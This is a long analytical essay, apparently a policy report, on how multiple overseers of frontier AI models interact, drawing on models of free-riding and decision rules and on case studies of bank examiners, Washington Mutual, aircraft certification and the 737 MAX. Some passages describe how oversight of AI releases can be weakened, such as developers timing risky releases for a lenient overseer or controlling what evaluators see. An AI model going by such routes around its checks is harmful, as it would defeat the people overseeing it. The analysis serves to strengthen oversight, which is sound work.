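A second overseer can also lead the first to work harder. If one evaluator passes a model and another finds a serious danger in it a week later, the first has an embarrassing failure to explain. A lone evaluator faces no such comparison and might never learn of its mistake.

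Adding this fear to Cheng's model changes the result considerably. Suppose an overseer suffers the usual punishment if both miss a danger, and a separate penalty if it misses one that the other catches. The table uses the less favourable of the two earlier cases, in which every halving of the miss rate takes the same effort and a second overseer would add nothing without the separate penalty.

| Penalty for being shown up, relative to the punishment for a shared miss | Each misses | Both miss |
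|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 10% |
| One tenth | 28% | 8.0% |
| Half | 17% | 2.9% |
| Equal | 10% | 1.0% |
| Double | 5% | 0.3% |

An overseer has no reason to relax if it is penalized as much for missing a danger its colleague catches as for missing one they both miss. The pair then gets the full benefit of independence. Even if the penalty for missing a danger the colleague catches is only half as large as the other penalty, it removes most of the misses, and if it is larger, each overseer becomes more careful than it would have been alone.

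Governments can also reward agencies for investing in expertise. Gersen suggests that if two agencies share authority and only one makes that investment, Congress could give it sole authority. American courts often presume that Congress gave the power to interpret a law to just one agency, and Gersen argues that this makes it harder to have agencies compete for authority. Competing agencies may also rush to be first instead of taking the time to be right.

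Some overseers have less reason to free-ride because their job is to disagree. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) describes work by the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell on agencies that challenge one another. The US Small Business Administration, for example, has an Office of Advocacy that often questions the costs of rules other agencies propose. The office can hardly rely on the agency that wrote a rule to challenge it. An AI evaluator explicitly assigned to find flaws in another evaluator's report would similarly have less reason to free-ride.

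The evidence for rivalry is weaker than the evidence for neglect. It consists mainly of models and legal argument, and none of it is comparable to the direct observation of thousands of doses. The effect of rivalry also depends on who rewards the overseers. If a developer chooses and pays its evaluators, they may compete to please it, and the one that finds the fewest problems may get the next contract.

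The fear of being shown up motivates overseers only if they examine some of the same things and people whose opinion matters to them can see what each one found. A joint report that gives only an agreed conclusion hides who caught a danger and who missed it. Each overseer should also record its findings before reading the other's, because otherwise the second can copy the first and neither will look worse. They can still compare notes afterwards and decide what to test next.

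These conditions are easier to meet when failures are discovered quickly. If failures stay hidden for years, as they may in frontier AI, an overseer is unlikely to be punished for them whether it works alone or with others. Testing overseers on models with deliberately hidden flaws would give each one a separate score much sooner. If the overseers did not know which models contained the flaws, they would have a reason to examine every model carefully.

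## When do more overseers cause false alarms or overload?

An overseer that fears missing a danger can protect itself by flagging more models, including safe ones. Even if no overseer does this, a new one adds its own false alarms as well as its ability to catch dangers. The decision rule determines how many of those false alarms stop a release.

Take five independent overseers that each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones.

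| Flags needed to stop a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any overseer can stop it) | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 (all must agree to stop it) | 41% | 0.00003% |

If any one of the five overseers can stop a release, the group misses almost no dangerous models but stops more than four times as many safe ones as a single overseer would. If all five must agree to stop a release, the group misses four times as many dangerous models as a single overseer. Majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single overseer. Requiring two flags instead of one prevents nine tenths of the false alarms and still misses only about one in 2,000 dangerous models.

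### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies the same trade-off in the choice of investment projects. It compares two ways of arranging a pair of screeners who sometimes misjudge a project. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy", either one's approval is enough, so a project that one screener rejects goes to the other. If each screener independently approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

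Applied to AI releases, a hierarchy lets any overseer stop a model, while a polyarchy stops a model only when all the overseers object. Sah and Stiglitz showed that it makes no difference whether the rule counts approvals or vetoes, as long as coordination takes no time or resources. In practice it can matter a great deal, because an overseer's late report delays a model that needs its approval but not one that can be released unless it vetoes.

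The two arrangements give different results only when the screeners disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether the average project with a mixed review is worth doing. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and two of the overseers in the example examine each model. They will disagree about 18% of the dangerous models and 9.5% of the safe ones, so 98% of the disputed models will be safe. Stopping every disputed model makes sense only if releasing a dangerous one does more than about 52 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

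Screeners may also adjust their standards to the structure they work in. When Sah and Stiglitz let each screener choose how promising a project had to look, screeners in a hierarchy approved projects more readily than those in a polyarchy, because they knew someone else would check their approvals. Screeners in a polyarchy had no such check, and they knew that some of the projects reaching them had already been rejected by another screener.

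An overseer that raises fewer flags when others can also stop a release is therefore not necessarily shirking. Suppose each of the five overseers gives every model a danger score, with errors that follow a bell curve, and flags the models above a cut-off. If each raises its cut-off until it flags 1% of safe models, it misses 27% of dangerous ones. But if any one of them can stop a release, the five miss only 0.15% of dangerous models and stop 5% of safe ones. Together they cause no more false alarms than one overseer did with the old cut-off, and far fewer misses.

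Raising each overseer's cut-off for sounding an alarm works only if the overseers are independent and can count on one another to do the work. An overseer that expects blame for every danger it misses has little reason to raise its cut-off, even if doing so would improve the group's decisions.

### How much worse is a miss?

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how many approvals a committee should require before accepting a project. The best number rises as bad projects become more common or more harmful. It also rises as the committee grows, but by less than one approval for each new member. If members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, the committee should require roughly one more approval for every two members it adds.

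If a government lets any overseer stop a release, each overseer it adds is one more that must approve. In this model, that means requiring too many approvals, unless misses are so harmful that unanimous approval remains the best rule. The next table shows how harmful misses would have to be for the five overseers, again assuming that one model in a hundred is dangerous. The last column uses the earlier invented example, in which all the overseers find the same tenth of dangerous models hard to catch. False alarms are independent in both columns.

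| Best number of flags to require | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, if misses are independent | The same, if overseers find the same models hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 45,000 times | Over 500 times |
| 2 | 260 to 45,000 times | 120 to 500 times |
| 3 | 1.5 to 260 times | 15 to 120 times |

The case for letting any single overseer stop a release is much stronger when overseers share blind spots. When their errors are independent, a dangerous model hardly ever gets only one flag, so requiring a second flag lets very few more dangerous models through. When overseers all struggle to assess the same models, a single flag may be the only warning.

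Even then, the harm from a miss has to be very large. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, US state bills use damage of more than $1 billion as one criterion for a catastrophe. If a miss cost $1 billion and the overseers shared blind spots, letting any one of them stop a release would be the best rule only if a false alarm cost less than about $2 million. A leading developer could probably lose that much in a short delay. If a miss could cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the limit would be about $20 billion, and few delays would cost that much.

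Making false alarms less harmful has the same effect as making misses more harmful. The most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt flight operations partly because a mistaken halt usually does little harm. For the same reason, an overseer's power to demand a few more days of testing is easier to justify than a power to cancel a release.

### NASA's two ways to fail

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and used it to study NASA before and after the accident. NASA can launch a shuttle that it should have held back, or hold back one that was ready. Requiring another approval makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so the structure of an agency's approvals affects which error it tends to make.

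Political pressure can push an agency towards either error. In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration, which had to decide how quickly to approve new AIDS drugs. Political leaders expect such agencies to prevent major accidents without holding up important technology. Changing the decision rule alone can't satisfy both demands. Satisfying both requires better overseers, or more overseers with a suitable rule.

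In practice, NASA's approvals also didn't work like a strict hierarchy. *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, recounts that Thiokol's first official recommendation was not to launch. In a strict hierarchy, that would have settled the matter, but Thiokol's managers could still withdraw the recommendation, and they did. An objection is much weaker than a veto if it has to persuade the people who want to launch.

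NASA's own safety staff provided little backup. Shuttle manager Arnold Aldrich told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident about five failures of communication or organisation that affected the launch decision. The commission attributed four of them to the safety programme: NASA lacked requirements for reporting problems, analysed trends poorly, misrepresented how critical some items were, and did not involve safety staff in critical discussions. An overseer can't stop a launch if it is excluded from the meeting where the decision is made, even if it has the formal power to do so.

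### Warnings that people stop heeding

False alarms can also lead to misses, because people learn to discount warnings that usually turn out to be wrong. If one model in a hundred is dangerous and any of the five overseers can stop a release, only about one stop in 23 will involve a dangerous model. If two overseers must flag a model to stop it, the share rises to nearly one in three, and if a majority must, to nine in ten. After twenty needless delays, a board will be tempted to overrule the next stop.

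Suppose the board overrules nine in ten stops that are based on a single flag. If the overseers are independent, the share of dangerous models released rises from 0.001% to about 0.04%, which is still very low. If they find the same models hard to judge, the share rises from 3.7% to 7.4%, so a lone warning is more valuable in this case and overruling it does more harm.

In these figures, a flag is only a yes or no. If an overseer explains what it found, the board can judge the flag better than it could from a count of past false alarms. Sah and Stiglitz also noted that a higher bureau could use the lower one's observations as well as its own, although passing them on would take resources.

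### When oversight takes too much time

Overseers can be a burden even if they never stop a release, because someone has to answer their questions. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* is about whether redundancy leads to overload, and it begins with a dispute between Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer. Friedrich thought government had become too large and complex for a single chain of command to ensure responsible behaviour. Agencies by then made policy as well as carrying it out, so he wanted to rely more on professional norms and officials' sense of responsibility, with additional ways of holding officials to account.

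Some evidence on the burden comes from public-private partnerships in China. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that private contractors had higher compliance costs where there was more bureaucratic redundancy, and that contracts with higher compliance costs were more likely to be terminated. The relationship between redundancy and cost was curved, so the same increase in redundancy did not always add the same cost. Government reforms that reduced the number of jurisdictions or centralised lawmaking weakened the effect.

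The results held after controlling for political and economic factors, but they are still associations. Because the study was about compliance costs, it also doesn't show how many bad projects the extra agencies caught, or whether some of the terminated contracts deserved to end.

Counting overseers is even less informative, because troubled projects attract investigators. The FBI took 12 years to put new case-management software in place, and Niskanen Center's *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* lists at least 18 government bodies that oversaw the work, plus outside experts. Some of these overseers may have become involved because the work was already going badly, so we can't conclude from their number that they caused the delay.

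Reviewing in sequence can save some effort. Sah and Stiglitz point out that every member of a committee evaluates every project, whereas a hierarchy drops a project at the first rejection. The saving would be small for AI overseers if most models are safe. In the example with five overseers, reviewing in sequence would average 4.5 reviews per model instead of five. The developer would also have to wait for each review to finish before the next began.

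### Do AI laws duplicate one another?

In the United States, complaints about duplicated AI rules come mainly from the White House, business groups and free-market commentators. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objects to a "growing patchwork" and counts more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators in 2025. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state but startups can't, while Chinese companies follow one national set of rules. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, warned that a patchwork could "hamper innovation" when he signed the state's AI law in 2024, Government Technology reports.

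The evidence on cost is weak, at least for frontier developers. Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado's law will leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. But that law addresses algorithmic discrimination, and the projection doesn't measure the cost of answering to several frontier safety regulators. The count of 1,100 covers bills on any AI subject, and a bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law. The argument about startups is also weak against the frontier laws of California and New York, which apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

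The supply of experts is a more serious concern. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* criticised a version of New York's law that required outside audits, warning that even wealthy developers might struggle to find auditors and face long waits. New York later dropped that requirement, but Illinois has since adopted one. If several states required separate audits, the same few specialists might do them all, which would raise costs without adding much independence.

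Supporters of overlapping rules can reply that developers need to do much of the work only once. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks it compared: write a safety plan, publish at least a version of it, assess the risks and reduce them. A developer could draft one set of documents and adapt it for each authority.

The frameworks differ more in their details. California and Illinois typically allow 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that meets the earliest deadline meets them all. But a report written in two days will contain less than one written in 15, so the developer may have to file again as it learns more.

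Some of the extra work addresses risks that other overseers leave out. The European code covers, for example, large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American state bills omit. Removing the European requirements in those areas would reduce paperwork, but it would also leave those risks unexamined.

Some state laws could also spare developers duplicate filings. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California and New York can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting serious incidents instead of the state's own. Illinois extends this option to safety plans and outside audits. A state agency must first find the federal standard suitable, which generally means at least roughly as strict as the state's. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when the law firm published its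 account in September, so the clauses offered little immediate relief.

A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaches it also violates state law. The clauses can therefore reduce paperwork without leaving enforcement to a single authority. But if every authority relies on the same file, they may all miss a danger that the developer left out of it. This is more likely with a shared risk assessment than with a report of an incident that has already happened, because the assessment depends on the developer's judgement about what to look for.

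## What happened when several agencies covered the same ground?

Models of overseers depend on guesses about how hard people work and how often their mistakes coincide, which can be checked against the records of real agencies. In American transport, banking, aviation and budgeting, pairs of public bodies have had overlapping duties for years at a time. The results depended largely on whether the second body collected its own evidence or accepted the first one's account.

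### Buses, trains and rival plans

Bendor's study, which became the book *Parallel Systems* (1985), was the main early test of Landau's claim. *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), an earlier version, compares three American regions.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail district served some of the same journeys. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two organisations were almost completely independent, a failure in one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone, as Landau would have predicted.

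In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both the buses and the trains. The system was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because of its conservative technical design. Its weakness was in management, as the agency's leaders apparently saw finishing the railway as their real job. They neglected the ageing buses for several years. There was no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

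The third case concerned planning in Minneapolis–St. Paul, where two regional agencies proposed rival designs for a transit system and the state legislature had to choose. Their arguments gave legislators time to study the options and made it harder for either agency to settle the result in advance. None of the participants had envisaged the final design. The rivalry also became personal, and the study recommends formal rules for such contests.

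Three regions with three different arrangements can't show how much redundancy adds on average, and Washington shows that good engineering can partly make up for a lack of redundancy. The Bay Area result is the most convincing because the mechanism is easy to observe. When one service stopped, the other kept running. When the 1989 earthquake later closed the Bay Bridge, many commuters switched to other bridges or to the rail tunnel under the bay, according to ACCESS magazine's *Redundancy: The Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*. In July 2013 rail workers went on strike, and METRO Magazine's *AC Transit carries thousands of extra riders during BART strike* (2013) reports that bus drivers still completed 99% of their scheduled runs.

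That summer, BART and AC Transit came close to shutting down at the same time. METRO Magazine's *BART, AC Transit workers may strike at same time* (2013) reports union leaders' warning that workers at both agencies might walk out if contract talks failed. Although the agencies were managed separately, a labour dispute involving both could have stopped both services.

Bank supervision is a closer comparison for AI oversight than public transit is, because bank examiners also look for hidden problems. A passenger who finds a station closed knows to look for a bus, but no one gets a similar signal when an overseer misses a danger.

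### Two examiners for one bank

Many American banks have state charters and answer to both state and federal supervisors. After a 1994 law encouraged the two to share the work, they began taking turns examining each bank, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive just as a bank gets into trouble. A consistent difference in their ratings therefore reflects the examiners rather than the banks.

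Both sets of examiners gathered their own evidence by reading documents, reviewing loans and meeting managers, and both used the same rating scale. But between 1996 and 2010 federal examiners were much stricter.

| Rating change | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Among banks that began with a federal examination, the average rating worsened by about 0.07 points at that examination, then improved by about 0.05 at the following state examination. State examiners reversed roughly 70% of the change. Some of the upgrades may have been deserved, because banks could have fixed the problems between examinations.

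Agarwal and colleagues also found that under the stricter federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but did not lend less. Some of these changes began in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for them. An AI developer that could predict a rotation between overseers might similarly time its riskiest releases for the more lenient overseer's turn.

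It is harder to tell which examiners were right. When the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. But examiners assign those ratings, so their own judgements partly determine the outcome. The gap was also wider in states where more banks failed, a finding that is less open to this objection. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the banks' trouble.

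They found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies were short of money and staff. They found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. A second overseer with honest staff and its own evidence may therefore still reach a different verdict because it gives more weight to local jobs.

*Fixing the Fracture*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, uses the study to argue that the two kinds of regulator "rarely apply the same rules in the same way". The ratings don't fully support that claim, since most banks' ratings seldom changed under either. The stronger criticism is of the rotation itself, which replaced a system where state and federal supervisors generally oversaw a bank at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared rotating banks, before and after the change, with similar banks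 that stayed under a single federal regulator. The rotating banks' ratings became more lenient, and they held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans, although their administrative costs also fell.

Rotation provides less redundancy than it appears to, because only one examiner looks at a time and each verdict replaces the one before. If one overseer flags a danger and the next can withdraw the flag, the pair may catch little more than the more lenient of the two would alone. A rule that kept the stricter rating until both agreed to lift it would preserve more of the benefit of redundancy, but also produce more false alarms.

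### Washington Mutual

Two agencies had unequal roles in overseeing Washington Mutual (WaMu), a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was its main supervisor, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits and monitored risks to the insurance fund. WaMu failed on September 25, 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. A sale to JPMorgan Chase spared the fund any loss, but the FDIC estimated that liquidating the bank would have cost the fund about $41.5 billion, enough to empty it.

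Washington Mutual failed mainly because of its own strategy of risky lending with weak controls, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the FDIC had both noticed this strategy. The FDIC's own risk rating for the bank diverged from the OTS's official one.

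| Date | FDIC's risk rating (A is best, E worst) | OTS rating (1 is best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had repeatedly criticised Washington Mutual's lending standards, but the agency kept rating the bank as sound and relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether it had fixed hundreds of problems. When the OTS finally asked for a board resolution in March 2008, a Washington Mutual official drafted it. Two OTS managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their regional director approved it anyway.

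The FDIC could have been a strong second check, but a 2002 agreement between the agencies restricted its access. It had to show the OTS that the bank was at high risk before it could send in extra examiners, but it needed access to the bank's records to find out whether that was true. The inspectors general called this logic circular. In 2006 the OTS refused an FDIC request, partly because it knew of no FDIC disagreement with its findings. It relented about two months later, after senior officials stepped in. The following year it let FDIC examiners in but kept them from reading the home loan files, although the FDIC's concern was weak lending standards.

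Better access might not have been enough. The FDIC thought the OTS's earlier ratings were appropriate, so it did not dispute the rating until mid-2008. The risks had not yet produced losses, and FDIC examiners said nobody could have predicted how suddenly house prices would fall and the mortgage market would shut. The FDIC used its internal rating to assess future risk but took the official rating to describe the bank's present condition, so both agencies could see the danger growing and still agree that the bank deserved a 2.

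The FDIC also had to rely on that official rating, together with the bank's capital level, to set WaMu's insurance premiums, and could not substitute its own assessment. WaMu therefore stayed in the safest insurance category until the end of 2007, and its growing risk had no effect on its premiums.

By the summer of 2008 the FDIC wanted a rating of 4 and $5 billion in new capital, but the OTS resisted both. To take enforcement action itself, the FDIC would normally have had to give the OTS 60 days to act and then persuade its own board, on which the OTS's director sat. It tried to persuade the OTS instead. The agencies agreed on a rating of 4 seven days before the bank failed.

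The OTS also had a financial reason to be patient with WaMu. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports that WaMu's examination fees made up a significant part of the OTS's budget. An insurer that stands to pay for a failure has different incentives, which is a reason to have one as a second overseer, but those incentives help little if the first overseer controls what the insurer can see.

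The inspectors general had the agencies' emails and files, so the evidence for how the overlap broke down is strong. Whether a more powerful FDIC would have saved WaMu is much less certain. The inspectors general conceded that even the benefits of earlier action by the OTS were speculative.

### Two readings of one wiring rule

Each aviation authority decides which aircraft may fly under its own registration, so several can check the same aircraft without asking each other's permission. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1992) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) both examined the Boeing 747-400. Their rules on segregating electrical wiring were worded identically, but the JAA interpreted "segregation" more strictly. The disagreement surfaced late, so Boeing redesigned the wiring only for Europe, which cost less than changing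 every aircraft.

The FAA and the JAA also disagreed about the floor of the upper deck. A newer rule required the floor to withstand the sudden loss of pressure from a 20-square-foot hole in the fuselage. The FAA exempted the 747-400 because its floor was identical to an earlier model's. The JAA insisted on the new standard, and Boeing modified aircraft it had already delivered to Europe. Together, the differences over the 747-400 cost Boeing $60 million to $90 million.

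The wiring dispute alone does not show whether the FAA had missed a danger or the JAA had raised a false alarm. As for the floor, the trade magazine FlightGlobal thought the Europeans had probably made the better decision. It also mentioned a suspicion that some disputes arose more from dislike of foreign designs than from concern about safety.

GAO's other examples fit that suspicion, but they also have a more favourable explanation. Both authorities required manufacturers to minimise the damage from an exploding engine. The FAA objected to how Europe's Airbus A340 met this requirement, and the JAA objected to the American MD-11, which the FAA had already approved. Neither authority was simply stricter. They may have favoured their own industries, or they may have noticed problems that engineers closer to the project had learned to accept.

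GAO considered much of the duplication wasteful. Boeing spent about $500,000 on an 11-hour flight test for the JAA after the FAA had run similar tests and five of the aircraft were already carrying passengers. An industry association estimated that removing duplication and differences would save American manufacturers between $800 million and $1 billion over ten years. Officials on both sides said their experts could do more for safety elsewhere. Boeing pointed to human factors, which it said played a part in over 70% of accidents.

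Authorities can save this effort through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's certificates instead of repeating the tests. Australia went further and began accepting American and European certificates without additional tests. A former head of the airline Qantas had reviewed the policy for the government and concluded that it would not reduce safety.

Whether that is true depends on how often the extra check would have caught what the first one missed. A small authority that mostly rereads the manufacturer's documents may lose very little by skipping its own check. But every country can reason the same way, much as an agency may free-ride on another's effort. If they all rely on one certificate, its errors will carry over into all their approvals, even though each country still issues its own.

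### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how serious such an error can be. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and that Boeing added an automated system, MCAS, to keep the handling consistent. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The first safety issue listed in the FAA's own review of the aircraft (2021) was the use of a single sensor for the angle of the oncoming air.

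After the crashes, the FAA invited other authorities to examine how it had certified the system. The review panel had members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of Europe, China, Brazil and Indonesia (Bellamy, 2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about what MCAS did, to assess Boeing's certification work properly. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says that Boeing employees who did part of that work had faced "undue pressures". PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from regulators.

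Any foreign authority that had relied on the American certificate inherited these weaknesses. The agreements GAO described in 1992 aimed to use the exporting country's test results as far as practical, though an importing country could still impose its own requirements. GAO also noted that the FAA relied on hundreds of manufacturers' employees to do tests and analyses, 447 of them at Boeing, while European authorities had no such system. A foreign authority could therefore rely on the FAA while the FAA relied on Boeing, so several countries' approvals might rest largely on one company's account of its own design.

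A fully separate foreign review might have caught the problem. European engineers sometimes objected to designs the FAA had accepted, as in the disputes over the 747-400, and they would not have depended on Boeing's staff in the way the FAA did. But they would still have needed Boeing to tell them what MCAS could do. The joint panel knew which system to examine because two aircraft had already crashed. Its report is good evidence of how the FAA's oversight failed, but much weaker evidence that another authority would have prevented the accidents.

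Foreign authorities did more than advise afterwards. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the international report's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation authorities. Before the MAX returned to service, the European authority wanted Boeing to correct wiring that might short-circuit, while the FAA and Boeing thought the matter less urgent, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA Argue Over MAX Wiring Issue*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources. In 2022 GAO still found key differences in how the two authorities oversee compliance work for new designs, according to Aviation Today's *New Report Compares EASA, FAA Approaches to Certifying New Commercial Airplanes* (2022).

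### Two sets of budget forecasts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had long produced the government's fiscal projections when Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1975 to challenge them. Rivalry between the two agencies had an unusually good chance of working because both publish forecasts of the same quantities, and within a few years everyone can see which was closer.

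Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, found that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had not improved the quality of fiscal projections or spurred its rival, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to do better. The OMB's projections had often become worse since the CBO was created. The two offices shared public and private information and produced work of similar quality.

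That similarity may explain why the rivalry was so weak. If both offices use much the same information, the same recession will surprise them both, and neither will look worse than the other. The CBO regards matching other forecasters as a respectable result. CBO (2013) reported that its economic forecasts had been about as good as those of the administration and a consensus of private forecasters.

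The study can't show what the OMB would have done without a rival. Forecasting may have become harder after 1975 for other reasons, and the OMB's projections might have deteriorated further if nobody had contradicted them. A second forecast also has purposes besides accuracy. In the mid-1990s the CBO was less optimistic than the White House, which gave Congress grounds to question parts of the president's budget. A second forecast can limit an office's power to choose convenient assumptions even if it is no more accurate over many years.

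### From these agencies to AI overseers

A second agency made the clearest difference when it had its own evidence and could act on it without the first agency's consent. Bay Area bus operators could run service without the rail district's permission, and European authorities could refuse an aircraft that the FAA had approved. The FDIC, by contrast, lacked the loan files and faced high barriers to acting alone. State and federal bank examiners had both evidence and authority, but each could undo the other's actions.

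An outside evaluator of AI models is usually closer to the FDIC's position, except that its access is controlled by the company it examines rather than by another regulator. Placing examiners inside the company, as bank supervisors do, doesn't guarantee better access. The FDIC had an examiner assigned full-time to WaMu from 2003 until the bank failed. Evaluators need to settle what they may see before they have evidence of a problem, because otherwise a developer could ask them to prove the danger before letting them look.

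Disagreement between AI overseers may cause less trouble than it did in aviation. Boeing had to rewire aircraft, whereas a developer can often change a model's safeguards with an update. Several overseers can also test copies of the same model at once, so they have less need to take turns than bank examiners do. They would still compete for the developer's staff time. And once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies if an overseer later objects.

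National borders offer less protection with frontier AI than they did with the 747-400. Boeing could build a separate version for Europe, and passengers on that version got whatever extra safety it provided. A developer can likewise withhold a model from one country or add safeguards there, but someone elsewhere could use the less restricted version to attack that country's computers or create a virus that spreads to it. A strict national overseer therefore has reason to care what other countries' overseers approve, since refusing to recognise their certificates will not keep out every danger they miss.

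## Who checks frontier AI developers, and where do the checks overlap?

Few overseers of frontier AI can block a product on their own, as each aviation authority could by keeping an aircraft off its register. Among the American, British and European public bodies with an oversight role in December 2026, only the European Union's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model. The others read what developers file, penalise developers for breaking rules, or test models with the developer's permission. A few private evaluators, invited by the developers, do much of the closest checking.

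### Laws, institutes and bills

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and make them restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. If the documents don't show whether a developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, an option the FDIC didn't have at WaMu.

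California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to report on themselves. A large developer must publish a safety plan and a report on each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in models that only its own staff use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

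The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have staff who can test a model for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. But both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers and can't block a release. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed both among its outside testers, under their earlier names. OpenAI gave outside testers of its o3 model early versions as well as the final candidates for launch.

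Congress could change how the United States oversees frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy newsletter Transformer compared three proposals, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would do the most for independence, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies without needing an invitation, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

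Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. The company argues that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside evaluators. How well that works would depend heavily on what those evaluators are allowed to see.

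### Safety teams and boards

A developer's own safety staff see more than any outsider and usually run the first tests, but they can stop a release only if the company's leaders back them. At OpenAI, the strongest internal check is the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 that this committee could halt a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, so its influence over any one release is indirect.

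A board adds a decision-maker with the power to stop a release, but it provides little new evidence because directors rarely test models themselves. They can miss a danger if nobody tells them about it.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

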